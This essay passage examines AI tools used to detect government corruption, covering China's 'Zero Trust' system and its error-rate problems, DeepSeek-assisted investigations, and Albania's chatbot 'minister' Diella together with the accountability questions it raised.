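Chinese authorities have used such programs for longer than most. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) describes a system that had helped to catch 8,721 officials since 2012. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. It could compare records from more than 150 government databases and use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road that the state had paid for. When an official or a relative bought a car or bid for a contract, the system estimated the chance that corruption was involved and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level.

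Whoever sets that level decides how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. If p is the chance that an official is guilty, L the harm of missing a guilty one and F the harm of accusing an innocent one, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when

p > F / (F + L)

If accusing an innocent person is as bad as missing a guilty one, the system should flag anyone whose chance of guilt exceeds 50%. If it is ten times worse, as a literal reading of Blackstone's ratio suggests, the threshold rises to about 91%.

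The 8,721 cases do not show how often the system was wrong. One of its researchers told Chen that it was right in most cases, but checking that would require knowing how many people it flagged and how many of them were innocent. Even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people when corruption is rare. If 1,000 of a province's 100,000 officials take bribes, a program that flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest officials will flag 900 corrupt officials and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the people it flags will be innocent.

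Human checks can limit the damage. An official in Ningxiang told Chen that his agency used the results only for reference and that people always made the final decision. But the researcher admitted that the system was not very good at explaining how it reached its conclusions. An investigator can check a suspicious payment himself, but he and the accused can do much less with an unexplained score. Most of the officials caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. That may have been merciful, but it also means many of the cases probably never got the scrutiny of a criminal trial.

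Only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, took part in the trial. They were relatively poor and far from the centres of power, and one researcher said they were chosen to avoid resistance from powerful officials. Some local governments still turned the system off. Corrupt officials had an obvious motive, but critics pointed out that no law authorised a machine to search such sensitive databases. Chen's report doesn't show which motive mattered more.

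More recent tools concentrate on public contracts. Reuters reported in The Standard that eight Chinese government agencies called in early 2026 for AI that can flag irregularities in tenders and signs of bid-rigging. According to the report, investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator in Zhejiang province, in January 2025 after a program flagged several public projects. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of the committees that chose the winners, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. An investigator said his agency could not look at every project, so the program supplied leads for people to follow.

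Looking for corruption seems a better use of AI than scoring people's private lives, because investigators can test a lead against other evidence. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Stefanie Kam reports that investigators in Suihua used the DeepSeek language model to find old-age payments still going to three dead people. Anyone can check whether a pensioner is dead without knowing how the model found the case. Kam also reports that DeepSeek traced a bribe through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, which would have taken three months by hand. But the Zhejiang case comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, whose makers had no reason to dwell on leads that came to nothing, so the published successes are weak evidence about error rates.

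The Party controls both the tools and the definition of misconduct. Kam notes that some senior officials have been accused of political disloyalty as well as corruption, and warns that aligning AI with the Party's norms could centralise power. A system that maps an official's friendships to find bribes can also find his political allies. If the Party changed the labels, investigators could use the same data to look for disloyalty, and the system might be just as efficient.

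### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in presenting AI as a substitute for officials who might be corrupt. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use a government website, and put it in charge of public procurement. Rama argued that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffees. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

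Rama's plan was more modest than the title suggested. According to El País, he said that the government was not delegating final decisions. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes four planned tasks: helping to draft descriptions of what the government wants to buy, specifying who can bid, setting price limits and checking bidders' documents. A human expert would review the recommendations.

A year later, Diella had done little of this. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Nobody can use Diella to judge whether AI reduces corruption in procurement, because there are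 no results to compare with those of human officials.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges, but that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of being central to the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and by September 2026 there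 was no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

The investigation still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument. The people who maintain a program can have relatives to favour, even though the program has none. A bribed member of a tender committee can favour a firm in one contract, but someone who can edit the eligibility rules could favour it in every contract, because the program would apply those rules consistently. Preventing this requires putting different people in control of the rules, the data and the software, and recording every change. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition politician, similarly told El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power.

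The opposition also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped somebody commit fraud. The government had named no one as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a software platform with no legal personality, not a member of the government. The court said that responsibility stays with whichever public body or official has the legal power to decide, and that they cannot use the technology as an excuse to avoid it. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court found it could not review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had given, so it did not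 confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

That answer is sound in principle, but it could be hard to apply. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a week may be legally responsible for all of them without having understood any. He could fairly complain if a court punished him for an error he could not have detected, but so could a losing bidder if the court excused him for that reason. The court also said that officials must supervise such systems and be able to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data. Officials can do that only if they have the time and expertise to notice signs of tampering.

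In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. He said that people with concerns would be able to check the whole process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That could be a strong safeguard, because losing bidders know the trade and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. They could check whether the program applied the criteria correctly, but they could tell whether someone had written the criteria to suit the winner only if the government also published who proposed each criterion and why.
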